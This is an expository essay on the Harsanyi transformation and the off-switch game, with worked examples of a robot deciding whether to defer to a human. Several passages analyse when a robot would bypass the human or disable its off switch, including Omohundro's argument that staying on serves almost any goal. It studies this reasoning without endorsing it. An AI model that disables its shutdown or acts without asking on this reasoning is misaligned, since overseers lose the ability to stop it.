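# The Harsanyi transformation and a robot's uncertainty about a human's utility function

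## The off-switch game and the problem of an unknown utility function

The Harsanyi transformation is a method in game theory for analysing games that the players do not fully know, and in particular games in which they do not know what the other players want. The economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, illustrated the problem with two firms competing on price. Neither firm knows the other's costs, so neither can work out what profit the other would make at any given pair of prices.

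Almost fifty years later, the same gap appeared in research on artificial intelligence. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a robot that works for a human and can disable its own off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is. They asked when such a robot would leave its switch alone. Answering this question requires a few terms from both decision theory and game theory.

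### Utility and expected utility

A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning a real number to every outcome. One outcome gets a number at least as high as another exactly when the person likes the first at least as much as the second. The numbers need not stand for money or pleasure. Someone who would rather give a sum to charity than spend it on dinner has a higher utility for the donation.

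When a choice has uncertain results, the usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. This is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over the outcomes, and P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the person chooses A.

Maximizing expected utility depends on the distances between utilities as well as the ranking of outcomes. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an umbrella example. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same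 ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

Utility numbers get their meaning from gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. An analyst could also set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, which would make Bangkok 4. Both scales represent the same preferences and lead to the same choices. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, so an analyst may set the utility of any one outcome to 0.

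### Games, strategies and trees

In game theory, a game is a situation with two or more decision-makers, called players, in which each player's result may depend on what the others do. A player's payoff is the utility she receives at the end.

A game in which the players move in turn is naturally drawn as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each branching point belongs to the player who moves there, each branch is an action she can take, and every path ends in a list of payoffs.

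A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. In *Strategic and extensive games*, Osborne (2005) gives an example in which the first player picks X or Y and the second player has two replies to each. The second player moves only once but has four strategies, because each must include a reply to X and a reply to Y.

Players do not always see what has happened before their turn. If the first player chooses X or Y behind a screen, the second has to reply without knowing which. Game theorists represent this with an information set, a group of points in the game tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every point in the set, since otherwise she could tell the points apart by her options. Because she does not know which point she has reached, her strategy names one action for the whole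 set.

### The rules of the off-switch game

Arguments about off switches had mostly been informal. Some people held that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a machine with a goal has a reason to stay on even if survival isn't one of its goals. Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, summarized this point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The game makes it possible to calculate whether a machine has a reason to resist shutdown.

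It has two players, a human H and a robot R. R has some action in view and moves first. It has three choices:

- **Act (a).** R carries out the action without asking. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this, but any way of bypassing H counts.
- **Defer (w(a)).** R tells H what it would like to do and waits for her reply.
- **Shut down (s).** R switches itself off.

H has a choice only if R defers. She can then allow the action (¬s), in which case R does what it announced, or switch R off (s). Let U_a be H's utility if R carries out the action. We can set the utility of shutdown to 0, whichever player causes it, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. H then prefers the action to shutdown if U_a is positive, and shutdown to the action if it is negative.

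| R's choice | H's reply: switch off (s) | H's reply: allow (¬s) |
|---|---|---|
| Defer, w(a) | 0 | U_a |
| Act, a | U_a | U_a |
| Shut down, s | 0 | 0 |

Payoff tables for two players normally have two numbers in each cell. One is enough here because R's payoff is H's payoff, and R has no comfort, survival or profit of its own to weigh against hers. Since only H's utility appears in the table, the model also avoids the old problem that one person's units of utility do not convert into another's.

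Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that H acts at least roughly in accordance with a utility function but cannot write that function down correctly. She may tell R a good deal about what she likes, but R still has some uncertainty about her utility function when the game begins. They argue that a robot without this uncertainty might still need an off switch, because H and R may also know different things about the world. For example, a robot could understand perfectly how much H values a quiet room and not know that builders have started work next door.

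The game is deliberately simple, with one human, one proposal and one round, and R incurs no penalty for disabling the switch. The four researchers offer it, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of many more complicated situations. They also assume that R maximises expected utility, which is a substantial idealisation. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts this assumption for the sake of argument but points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The game's results are about an ideal agent, and how far they apply to any actual system is a separate question.

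### A booking that may be a mistake

Suppose that R is a personal assistant and proposes to make a non-refundable hotel booking for H. The booking is worth 8 to her if it suits her well, 2 if it is only slightly better than no booking, and −10 if she would regret it. H knows which of the three is true. R does not, and it gives them these probabilities:

| Value of the booking to H (U_a) | R's probability | Value × probability |
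|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| −10 | 0.3 | −3.0 |
| **Expected value** | | **1.4** |

If R had to choose between booking and shutting down, it would book, since 1.4 is more than 0. That would be a bad mistake three times in ten.

The example simplifies one that Russell published in 2019 and that Neth retells. In Russell's version, the robot is uncertain about the value of a hotel booking and treats it as uniformly distributed from −40 to 60, with an average of 10. Using three values instead of a continuum illustrates the same point with less arithmetic.

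The example also shows why H has to be a player and not just part of the robot's surroundings. Suppose a faulty switch takes her place and, after R defers, lets the booking go ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the booking is worth to H. Deferring would then be worth 1.4p to R, which is less than the 1.4 from booking outright unless p equals 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a strike of lightning. A human is different because her reply depends on U_a. She is likely to stop the booking when it is bad for her and let it through when it is good, which can give R a reason to defer.

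### Incomplete and imperfect information

Harsanyi distinguished incomplete from imperfect information in a footnote. Information is incomplete when some player does not fully know the rules of the game. It is imperfect when some player has not observed all the earlier moves, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards.

A poker player has imperfect information because she cannot see her opponents' cards. But in the textbook version of the game her information is complete. She knows all the rules, including what is in the pack, which hands beat which and who collects the pot, and she knows that everyone at the table is playing for the money.

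In the off-switch game, by contrast, no move comes before R's, so R has not missed one. R is instead uncertain about the payoffs, which are part of the rules of the game. Harsanyi counted as rules the players' payoff functions, the strategies and physical means available to them, and how much each player knows about all this. He allowed that players may lack full information even about their own payoff functions, though he set that possibility aside when he explained the basic difficulty. R is such a player, because its payoff is H's payoff and it does not know what she wants.

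When Harsanyi wrote, game theory had an extensive literature on imperfect information but almost nothing on incomplete information. He called this a major deficiency because people in economic, political and military life often lack important facts about the "game" they are in.

The booking example shows where the standard tools stop working. R has three branches at the root of the game tree and H has two after a deferral, so play can end in four ways. The two endings that involve shutdown have a payoff of 0. The other two, where R books at once and where H allows the booking, should have a payoff equal to the value of U_a, but R does not know that value.

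Writing the average, 1.4, at both of those ends would misrepresent H, who knows whether the booking is worth 8, 2 or −10 to her. A tree with 1.4 at its ends describes a human who would always allow the booking, but the real H has every reason to stop it when it is worth −10, which is the situation the off switch exists for. Averaging often works for a decision-maker acting alone. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices in an uncertain environment, the agent can replace its uncertainty about rewards with their average and behave exactly as before, provided that it has no way of learning more about them.

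Another attempt is to draw three trees, one for each value. Each tree correctly shows a game that H and R might be playing, but R cannot tell which game it is in, and booking outright is a fine choice in two of them and a bad one in the third. None of the trees contains the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. An information set cannot represent R's uncertainty here, because it groups points within a single tree, and these three trees have no common root.

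Harsanyi's solution was essentially to supply the root, a chance move that selects the tree and whose result only H sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called U_a the human's "type", which is Harsanyi's term, and assumed that it comes from a known probability distribution, but they did not present their analysis as an application of his method. A year later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg, Mikael Böörs, Elliot Catt, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, applied the Harsanyi transformation by name. The paper classified the off-switch game as a game of incomplete information because R is uncertain about the game's rules. It also treated the game as a model of any situation in which an artificial agent can leave a decision to a human.

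## Types: how an unknown utility function becomes a private characteristic

Harsanyi thought game theory had made so little progress with incomplete information because incomplete information leads to an endless chain of beliefs. A player who does not know what her opponent wants has to form a belief about it. Her opponent is in the same position, so she also needs a belief about the opponent's beliefs about her, then one about what the opponent thinks she believes, and so on. Harsanyi's 1967 paper used the idea of a player's type to replace this chain with a single probability distribution.

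### The regress of beliefs

Take the two firms that compete on price, and call their payoff functions U₁ and U₂. If the firms express their beliefs as probabilities, the first three orders of belief for firm 1 are these:

| Order | Notation | What the belief is about |
|---|---|---|
| First | P₁¹(U₂) | Firm 2's payoff function |
| Second | P₁²(P₂¹) | Firm 2's first-order belief, which is about U₁ |
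| Third | P₁³(P₂²) | Firm 2's second-order belief, which is about firm 1's first-order belief |

Firm 1 can use all three orders of belief. Its first-order belief matters because a rival with low costs will probably charge a low price. Its second-order belief matters because firm 2 sets its price partly by forecasting firm 1's price, and that forecast depends on what firm 2 thinks firm 1's costs are. Its third-order belief matters because, to forecast firm 1's price, firm 2 must also guess what firm 1 expects from firm 2.

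In general, player i's belief of order k is a probability distribution over the beliefs of order k − 1 that player j might hold. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order beliefs and (n − 1)² second-order ones, so a firm with four rivals has sixteen second-order beliefs. This assumes that players know their own payoff functions, and Harsanyi remarked that the sequences become even more complicated if they do not.

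The mathematics is awkward too, since a second-order belief is a distribution over distributions over functions. Robert Aumann had shown that such objects can be defined properly. Harsanyi accepted this but thought any model built on them would still be extremely cumbersome. He wanted a game of complete information that a player could treat as equivalent to the original, so that the usual methods would apply.

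*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) puts "games of incomplete information" in quotation marks for this reason. According to the textbook, there are, strictly speaking, only situations of incomplete information in which people play a game, and Harsanyi's theory is a way of turning such a situation into a proper game.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Harsanyi began by reducing the number of things that a player might not know. He listed three:

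1. The physical outcome that each combination of strategies produces.
2. The utility that a player gets from each physical outcome.
3. The strategies that a player has available.

The first two combine easily. A payoff function takes the players' strategies and returns a player's utility, so it is the outcome function followed by the utility function. A player who is unsure of either is therefore unsure of the payoff function. In the off-switch game, R may know that H hates street noise but not whether the hotel is on a busy road, or it may know about the road but not how H feels about noise. R is unsure about U_a in both cases, so the game can model them the same way.

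The third kind takes more work. Harsanyi gave the example of an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. If a strategy means firing a given percentage of the guns, the army knows the enemy can do it but not how much destruction will follow. If it means firing a given number of guns, the army does not know whether the enemy can do it at all. The same ignorance can therefore be of the first kind or the third, depending on how we describe the strategies.

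Harsanyi eliminated the third heading by letting every player have every strategy that anyone thinks she might have, and attaching an extremely low payoff to the ones she really lacks. Suppose R does not know whether H will see its message in time to stop the booking. We can let her press the switch in every case, but give her a payoff of −1,000,000 for pressing it when she would have been too late. She will then never press it in those cases.

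Harsanyi treated ignorance about what others know in the same way. If R does not know whether H has heard about the builders next door, R does not know whether she can use the strategy "stop the booking if there are builders, otherwise allow it", because she cannot make her reply depend on builders she has not heard about.

The low-payoff device works only if players choose rationally. If H occasionally presses the wrong button, she will sometimes receive the −1,000,000, and that payoff will dominate R's calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that work on Bayesian games normally assumes that every player chooses optimally given her information. It describes this as a convention that Harsanyi and later researchers followed, though his formalism does not require it. The convention matters for a game about off switches because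 people make mistakes with them.

### Sorting the unknowns

All the ignorance now concerns payoff functions. Harsanyi's next step was to write each payoff function as a formula that everybody knows, with some parameters that not everybody knows, and to sort the parameters according to who knows them:

x_i = V_i*(s₁, …, s_n; a₀, a₁, …, a_n)

Here x_i is player i's payoff and s₁ to s_n are the players' strategies. The vector a₀ contains the parameters that no player knows, and a_k contains those that player k knows but at least one other player does not. If two players know such a parameter, it goes into both of their vectors.

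The parameters in a_k may belong to another player's payoff function. The off-switch game depends on this, because U_a is a parameter of both R's and H's payoff functions, and H is the one who knows it.

The vector a₀ can be removed by averaging. Nobody can make her strategy depend on something that nobody knows, so a player who maximises expected utility loses nothing by replacing each payoff with its expected value. In the simplest case, where a₀ has finitely many values and is unrelated to what the players know privately, the new payoff function is

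V_i = Σ P_i(a₀) · V_i*(s₁, …, s_n; a₀, a₁, …, a_n)

with the sum running over the values of a₀. Suppose that one of the bookings is worth 12 to H in sunshine and 4 in rain, and that H and R both think sunshine has probability 0.5. The booking is then worth 8. The figure of 8 in the booking example could have come about in this way, and neither player's reasoning would change. The probabilities P_i are player i's own, however, so two players who disagree about the weather will arrive at different averages.

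The remaining private information is about payoffs, and Harsanyi added private beliefs. Each player has a probability distribution over the things she does not know, and other players may not know what that distribution is. As with payoffs, he represented it by a formula that everyone knows and a vector b_i of parameters that some or all of the other players do not know. For example, if firm 1 has bought a report on firm 2's finances, a₁ describes firm 1's own costs and b₁ describes what it believes about firm 2 after reading the report.

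The two vectors together make up

c_i = (a_i, b_i)

Harsanyi called c_i an "information vector" because it contains everything that player i knows and the others do not all know. He also called it an "attribute vector" because it describes the player herself, including her resources, her preferences and her view of the world. Each possible value of c_i is a type of player i. A player always knows her own type but generally does not know anyone else's. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, tells students more briefly that a type determines a player's "tastes and thoughts".

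This step turns an unknown utility function into a private characteristic. R, which did not know the rules of the game before, now knows them, including a formula for H's payoff, and lacks one fact about H.

### One distribution for everybody

Harsanyi called the result the standard form of the game. For each player i, it specifies the strategies S_i, the possible types C_i, the payoff function V_i, and the beliefs P_i(c₋ᵢ | c_i), which are the probabilities she assigns to all the other players' types, c₋ᵢ, given that her own type is c_i.

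The list still describes a game of incomplete information, because each player's beliefs are her own and do not come from the rules. To get a game of complete information, Harsanyi kept the strategies, types and payoff functions and replaced the separate beliefs with one joint distribution, R*(c₁, …, c_n), which he called the basic probability distribution of the game. (The star distinguishes it from the robot R.) Chance draws every player's type from this prior, which all the players know. Each player then learns only her own type. Harsanyi called a game in this form a Bayesian game.

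The new game can stand in for the old one only if a player has the same beliefs in both. Harsanyi therefore called the two games Bayes-equivalent if they have the same strategies, types and payoff functions, and if for every player i

P_i(c₋ᵢ | c_i) = R*(c₋ᵢ | c_i)

The left side gives the beliefs the player actually holds, and the right side gives the probabilities she would calculate from R* after learning her type.

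In a made-up example, two firms each have low or high costs. R* gives probability 0.4 to both having low costs, 0.4 to both having high costs, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. If firm 1 has low costs, it calculates that firm 2 also has low costs with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If firm 1 has high costs, this probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. This R* fits a real pair of firms only if each firm, given its own costs, thinks the other has the same costs with probability 0.8. A single table of four probabilities then represents both firms' beliefs, including how each firm's belief about its rival depends on its own costs.

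Under Harsanyi's Postulate 1, if the two games are Bayes-equivalent for a player, they are completely equivalent for her game-theoretically, so she should choose her strategy by the same rule in both.

The Harsanyi transformation replaces a player's personal probabilities with the known odds of a lottery. Harsanyi argued that this makes no difference to a player who follows what he called the Bayesian hypothesis, which means that she assigns probabilities to everything she is unsure of and maximises her expected payoff. Such a player is indifferent between betting on an event she believes has a 0.3 chance of happening and betting on a roulette wheel with a 0.3 chance of winning. Many people would rather bet on the wheel, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, lists several later constructions that allow for it, including one by Ahn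 in which a player holds a set of probability distributions instead of one.

The postulate also covers only one player at a time, and the parameters so far have been sorted as that player sees the situation. Another player might list different possible types, and the equivalence may not hold for her. There may also be no R* that matches every player's beliefs at once, a possibility Harsanyi left to the third part of his paper.

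### Three ways to picture the lottery

The chance move is a fiction, since no lottery gave H her feelings about hotels. Harsanyi knew this, and he compared three versions of the move. All three give the players the same information and probabilities and, for practical purposes, the same payoffs, but each has a feature that is hard to believe or to fit into game theory.

In the random-vector model, which is the Bayesian game itself, the players exist from the start and chance then determines their attributes. H therefore exists before she has any view about the hotel, so it seems she could choose her strategy before she learns her type. In that case she needs a plan that covers every type, which Harsanyi called a normalized strategy. In the booking example H has two replies and three types, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 normalized strategies. One of them is to allow the booking if it is worth 8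 or 2 and stop it if it is worth −10.

It makes no difference whether H chooses her plan before or after learning her type. Each type has a positive probability, so a plan with the highest average payoff must include a best reply for every type. Otherwise, she could raise the average by correcting the wrong reply. Harsanyi proved a general result of this kind but warned that in some other games, such as bargaining games, treating the players as if they chose before learning their types can give strange answers.

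The prior-lottery model draws the players from populations. For example, a company might supply booking assistants to many customers. The proposed hotel is worth 8 to half of them, 2 to a fifth, and −10 to the rest. Chance picks one customer to be H. Harsanyi thought this model best represented how real situations arise. It shows the process as it would look to an outside observer who knows everything the players have in common and none of their private information. But he objected to it on formal grounds, because the definition of a game requires the players' identities to be fixed before anything happens, and here the first move decides who they are.

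Reinhard Selten suggested the third version, the posterior-lottery model, to Harsanyi in private communication. It has a separate player for every type, so the booking example has four players, the robot and one human for each value of the booking. All four choose their strategies before a lottery picks one of the three humans to play against the robot. The other two receive 0. No player has to exist without a type, but two of the humans in the game do not correspond to real people.

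Selten's version also changes the scale of the payoffs. The human with the bad booking has a 0.3 chance of taking part, so her expected payoff from any strategy is 0.3 times what it would be in the Bayesian game. Harsanyi thought this did not matter, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. The Selten game has an advantage over the other versions because an analyst can still construct it when no common R* exists.

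The choice of picture affects where a robot designer might get the probabilities. If the human is pictured as drawn from a population of customers, the designer might estimate them by counting customers of each type. The other two versions don't suggest such a method, and a robot that has served only one person has no population to count.

### The off-switch game in standard form

We can now fill in each element for the booking example:

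| Element | Human H | Robot R |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | If R defers: allow or switch off | Act, defer or shut down |
| Types | U_a = 8, U_a = 2 or U_a = −10 | One type |
| Payoff function | U_a if the booking goes ahead, 0 if not | The same |
| Belief about the other's type | Certain of R's only type | 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 |

Because R has only one type, the basic distribution R* consists of the same three probabilities.

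In Harsanyi's notation, H's payoff vector a_H is the number U_a. Her belief vector b_H is empty because R has no private information for her to have beliefs about. Both of R's vectors are empty. Since R learns nothing private, its beliefs after the chance move are the same as the prior. This equality is the condition for Bayes-equivalence in this game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume it when they set R's initial belief about U_a equal to the distribution that U_a comes from. Because R has only one type, a suitable R* always exists, since R's own belief can serve as R*.

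Giving R only one type assumes that H knows R's objective and the probabilities it assigns, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If she did not know whether R puts the risk of a regretted booking at 0.3 or at 0.1, R would have two types with the same payoffs and different belief vectors. In this game the extra type would not change her behaviour, because when R defers she compares U_a with 0, whatever R thinks of the hotel. R's opinion would matter if R knew something about the hotel that she did not, because she might then learn something from R's decision to defer.

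R could be uncertain about H's whole utility function, with a value for every hotel in the city, so her type need not be a single number. Wängberg and colleagues start from this more general case, in which Nature picks a function from outcomes to utilities, and then use only the value that function gives to the proposed action. Because there is only one proposal and shutdown is fixed at 0, two utility functions that give this booking the same value lead to the same play, and the game can treat them as one type.

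### When the human does not know either

A type is what a player privately knows, which may differ from what is true of her. For example, people often do not know how much they will enjoy a hotel. Suppose that H knows no more about this than R does and gives the three values the same probabilities as R does.

U_a then moves from a_H to a₀, the list of things that no player knows, and Harsanyi's procedure averages over it. The booking is then worth its average, 1.4, to both players, and H has only one type left. If R defers, H compares 1.4 with 0 and allows the booking, so R gets 1.4 whether it defers or books at once, and gains nothing by asking. If the average were negative, H would always switch R off, and deferring would be worth the same as shutting down.

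R is equally uncertain about U_a in both versions, but in the second H has no private information about it, so R no longer has a reason to leave the decision to her. Making a robot uncertain about human preferences is therefore not enough to give it a reason to defer to humans who are just as uncertain.

Intermediate cases work the same way. Suppose H can tell whether she would regret the booking, but cannot distinguish a perfect hotel from one that is merely acceptable. She then has two types, one with probability 0.3 and a value of −10, and the other with probability 0.7 and a value equal to the weighted average of the two good outcomes, (0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.7, or about 6.3. She stops the booking in the first case and allows it in the second, as she would if she knew everything.

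Now suppose she can recognise a perfect hotel but cannot tell an acceptable one from a terrible one. Her types are 8, with probability 0.5, and (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10)) / 0.5 = −5.2, also with probability 0.5. She will stop every booking of the second type, including the acceptable ones. Her ignorance does damage here because she cannot tell some good bookings from bad ones, whereas in the previous case the bookings she could not tell apart had utilities of the same sign.

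The case is more troublesome if neither player knows U_a and they disagree about it. Both players have the same payoff, U_a, but Harsanyi averages it with each player's own probabilities, so their averaged payoffs can differ. Suppose that R's average is 1.4 and H's is −1, and that R knows this but does not treat her pessimism as evidence. R expects her to switch it off if it asks, which is worth 0, and expects 1.4 from booking without asking. It will therefore book without asking, even though its only goal is to do what is best for H.

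### How a type contains a hierarchy of beliefs

Harsanyi set out to avoid the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. In fact his types contain the whole chain, in a much more compact form. Siniscalchi shows this with a small table. His version uses letters for the facts that the players are unsure about. If we read them as low and high costs, it describes two firms, each with two possible belief vectors:

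| Belief vector | What the firm believes about the other firm |
|---|---|
| Firm 1, t₁ | Low costs and t₂, with probability 1 |
| Firm 1, t₁′ | Low costs and t₂′, 0.3; high costs and t₂′, 0.7 |
| Firm 2, t₂ | Low costs and t₁′, 0.5; high costs and t₁, 0.5 |
| Firm 2, t₂′ | High costs and t₁′, with probability 1 |

Suppose that firm 1's belief vector is t₁. The first row gives its first-order belief, which is that firm 2 is certain to have low costs. At the second order, firm 1 is certain that firm 2 has t₂ and therefore, by the third row, that firm 2 thinks firm 1 is equally likely to have low or high costs. t₂ also assigns probability 0.5 to firm 1 having t₁′, which assigns probability 0.7 to firm 2 having high costs. So at the third order, firm 1 is certain that firm 2 assigns probability 0.5 to firm 1 believing that firm 2 has high costs with probability 0.7. The four rows determine firm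 1's beliefs at every higher order in the same way.

The definition is circular, since a type is partly a belief about other types. Some chains of beliefs cannot be written as types because they are incoherent. A firm's second-order belief covers its rival's costs as well as its rival's opinions, so it must imply the same probabilities for those costs as the first-order belief does. No type produces a chain that gives low costs a probability of 0.7 at one level and 0.4 at the next.

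Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, formally modeled the infinite hierarchies of beliefs and showed that the model leads back to a Bayesian game of Harsanyi's kind. Siniscalchi credits them, along with two slightly earlier papers by Böge and his co-authors, with the first constructions of the universal type space, but he follows a later, simpler method by Brandenburger and Dekel. They start with all the coherent hierarchies and discard those in which a player has any doubt that the other's beliefs are coherent. Then they discard those in which she doubts that the other is sure of this about her, and so on. Each surviving hierarchy corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other player's surviving hierarchies. Because a type is defined by such a distribution, the surviving hierarchies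 form a type space, and every smaller type space fits inside it.

This answers the worry that Harsanyi's shortcut might leave out some coherent pattern of beliefs. However, *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on the pricing of information, calls the universal space the correct general answer but useless for computation, because the second level already consists of probability distributions over a continuum. Mertens and Zamir partly eased this problem by showing that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game. In practice, an analyst writes down a few types and accepts the assumptions that come with them.

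Two later papers qualify this account. In *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability*, Ely and Pęski show by example that the ordinary chain of beliefs does not always contain everything about a player's information that affects her behaviour. They find that chains built from conditional beliefs are sufficient for rationalizable behaviour (roughly, behaviour that a player can justify by some belief about equally rational opponents). *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* points out that Harsanyi's types assume players who can reason to any depth, while a real person may think about what others think and stop there. The paper extends the type space to players of limited depth, but then no single space contains all the others.

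The off-switch game needs very little of this depth. H is certain of R's probabilities for U_a, R is certain that she is certain, and every higher level repeats the pattern. To reply well, H only has to know whether she wants the booking. She does not need even the second level, so she can play as well without considering R's beliefs as she could by following every level. R needs beliefs about what H wants and how she will act on it.

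## Nature's move and information sets: the off-switch game as a tree

The standard form lists each player's strategies, types, payoffs and beliefs, but not the order in which the players move. In the off-switch game, H moves after R, and only if R asks her. A game tree shows this order and what each player has observed before choosing. Wängberg and colleagues draw the tree with a single branch that stands for any value of U_a. The booking has only three possible values, so we can draw a branch for each.

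### Building the tree

The root belongs to Nature, the fictitious player that makes the chance moves. Three branches leave the root, labelled 8, 2 and −10, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) assigns no payoffs to Nature, and under the same convention H and R are the only real players here.

Each branch leads to a decision point for R, so R has three of them. Each of these has three branches of its own, for act, defer and shut down. Acting or shutting down ends the game. Deferring leads to a decision point for H, who can allow the booking or switch R off, and either choice ends the game. The tree has seven points at which Nature or a player moves and twelve at which the game ends.

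The payoffs go at the twelve ends. In each pair below, the first number is R's payoff and the second is H's.

| Nature's draw | R acts | R defers, H allows | R defers, H switches off | R shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (probability 0.5) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 (probability 0.2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| −10 (probability 0.3) | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

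The last step is to mark what the players know. R has not seen Nature's move, so a dashed line joins its three decision points into one information set. H has seen the move, so each of her decision points is an information set of its own.

R has the same three actions at every point in its set, as an information set requires. Bonanno's definition of a game tree also requires that no point in a set come before another point in the same set, which holds here because R's three points lie on different branches. Players must also remember what they knew and did earlier, which holds trivially because neither player moves more than once.

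The dashed line matters as much as the payoffs. If we draw a second one around H's three points, she knows no more about the hotel than R does, and R gains nothing by asking her. If we erase R's line instead, R knows what H wants. Both changes leave the branches and payoffs the same.

In Harsanyi's terms, the tree has complete but imperfect information, because both players know the whole tree but R does not observe Nature's move. Some textbooks would call this a game of incomplete information. Rasmusen (2009) explains that economists gradually came to use that term for the transformed game. In this newer usage, information is incomplete if Nature moves first and at least one player does not observe the move.

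### Three strategies for the robot and eight for the human

R would like to book the hotel when the booking is worth 8 or 2 and shut down when it is worth −10, but it cannot, because it has to make the same choice at all three of its decision points. It therefore has three strategies: act, defer and shut down. Without the dashed line, it could choose separately at each point and would have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies.

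H's strategy is a function from types to replies:

σ: {8, 2, −10} → {allow, switch off}

These functions are H's eight normalized strategies. One of Bonanno's examples has the same structure. A player looks into an envelope that contains $100, $200 or $300 and then decides whether to propose a trade. She has eight strategies, one for each way of assigning "pass" or "trade" to the three amounts. Her opponent must accept or refuse without looking into his own envelope, so he has only two strategies.

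By the time H replies, she knows her type and needs only one of the three replies in her strategy. R needs to consider all three. The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* make this point in general terms: players who are unsure of someone's type must base their choices on her entire mapping from types to actions. For R, the value of deferring depends on what H would do with a good booking, a mediocre one and a terrible one, each weighted by its probability:

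| H's reply to 8 | H's reply to 2 | H's reply to −10 | Expected value if R defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Switch off | 4.4 |
| Allow | Switch off | Switch off | 4.0 |
| Allow | Allow | Allow | 1.4 |
| Allow | Switch off | Allow | 1.0 |
| Switch off | Allow | Switch off | 0.4 |
| Switch off | Switch off | Switch off | 0 |
| Switch off | Allow | Allow | −2.6 |
| Switch off | Switch off | Allow | −3.0 |

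The expected value is 1.4 if R acts and 0 if R shuts down, whatever H's strategy. Whether R should defer therefore depends on which of the eight strategies it expects H to follow.

### Solving the tree from the end

We can answer this by backward induction. We first work out what the last player would do at each of her decision points and replace each point with the payoffs that follow from her choice. We then do the same for the player who moves before her, and so on until no players are left.

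H moves last and compares the booking's worth with the 0 she gets by switching R off. She allows the booking if it is worth 8 or 2, and switches R off if it is worth −10. We can therefore replace her three decision points with the payoffs (8, 8), (2, 2) and (0, 0).

What remains is a decision for R alone. It cannot tell its three points apart, so it weights the results by their probabilities:

- Act: 1.4, the average value of the booking
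- Defer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.4
- Shut down: 0

R defers. Deferring yields 3 more than acting, entirely because H prevents the terrible booking, which has a probability of 0.3 and would lose 10. Deferring also yields as much as R could get by knowing Nature's move. A robot that knew the move could use any of the 27 strategies, including booking in the first two cases and shutting down in the third, which also yields 4.4. The next section gives the general theorem behind this result.

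A prior with many values would make the tree very large, and a continuous one would give it infinitely many branches. Wängberg and colleagues merge all the branches on which U_a has the same sign, since H's reply depends only on the sign. In the booking example, 8 and 2 become a single branch with probability 0.7 and an average value of about 6.3. Russell's version, with values spread evenly from −40 to 60, has only two branches after merging, one with probability 0.6 and an average of 30, and the other with probability 0.4 and an average of −20. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10, as before, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

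Wängberg and colleagues' simplified tree replaces the averages at its ends with 1 and −1. They justify this by the rule that multiplying payoffs by a positive number does not affect strategic play. The rule works for H, who knows which branch she is on, but R has to compare payoffs across branches, and shrinking one branch more than another can change its choice. For example, if a booking has a 0.7 chance of being worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of being worth −10, acting is worth −2.3, so R would rather shut down. With payoffs of 1 and −1, acting would appear to be worth 0.4. Wängberg and colleagues avoid this error by keeping the two averages as separate quantities and using them to calculate R's expected payoffs.

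### An equilibrium that depends on an implausible reply

Backward induction is useful even in a game this small because the game has several Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium, the most familiar solution concept in game theory, is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. One equilibrium of this game combines R's decision to defer with H's plan to stop only the terrible booking.

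Suppose H's strategy is to switch R off whatever the booking is worth, and R's is to act without asking her. R cannot gain by deferring, because H would stop every booking and R would get 0 instead of 1.4. H cannot gain by changing her strategy, because R never asks her. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which R bypasses a perfectly rational human.

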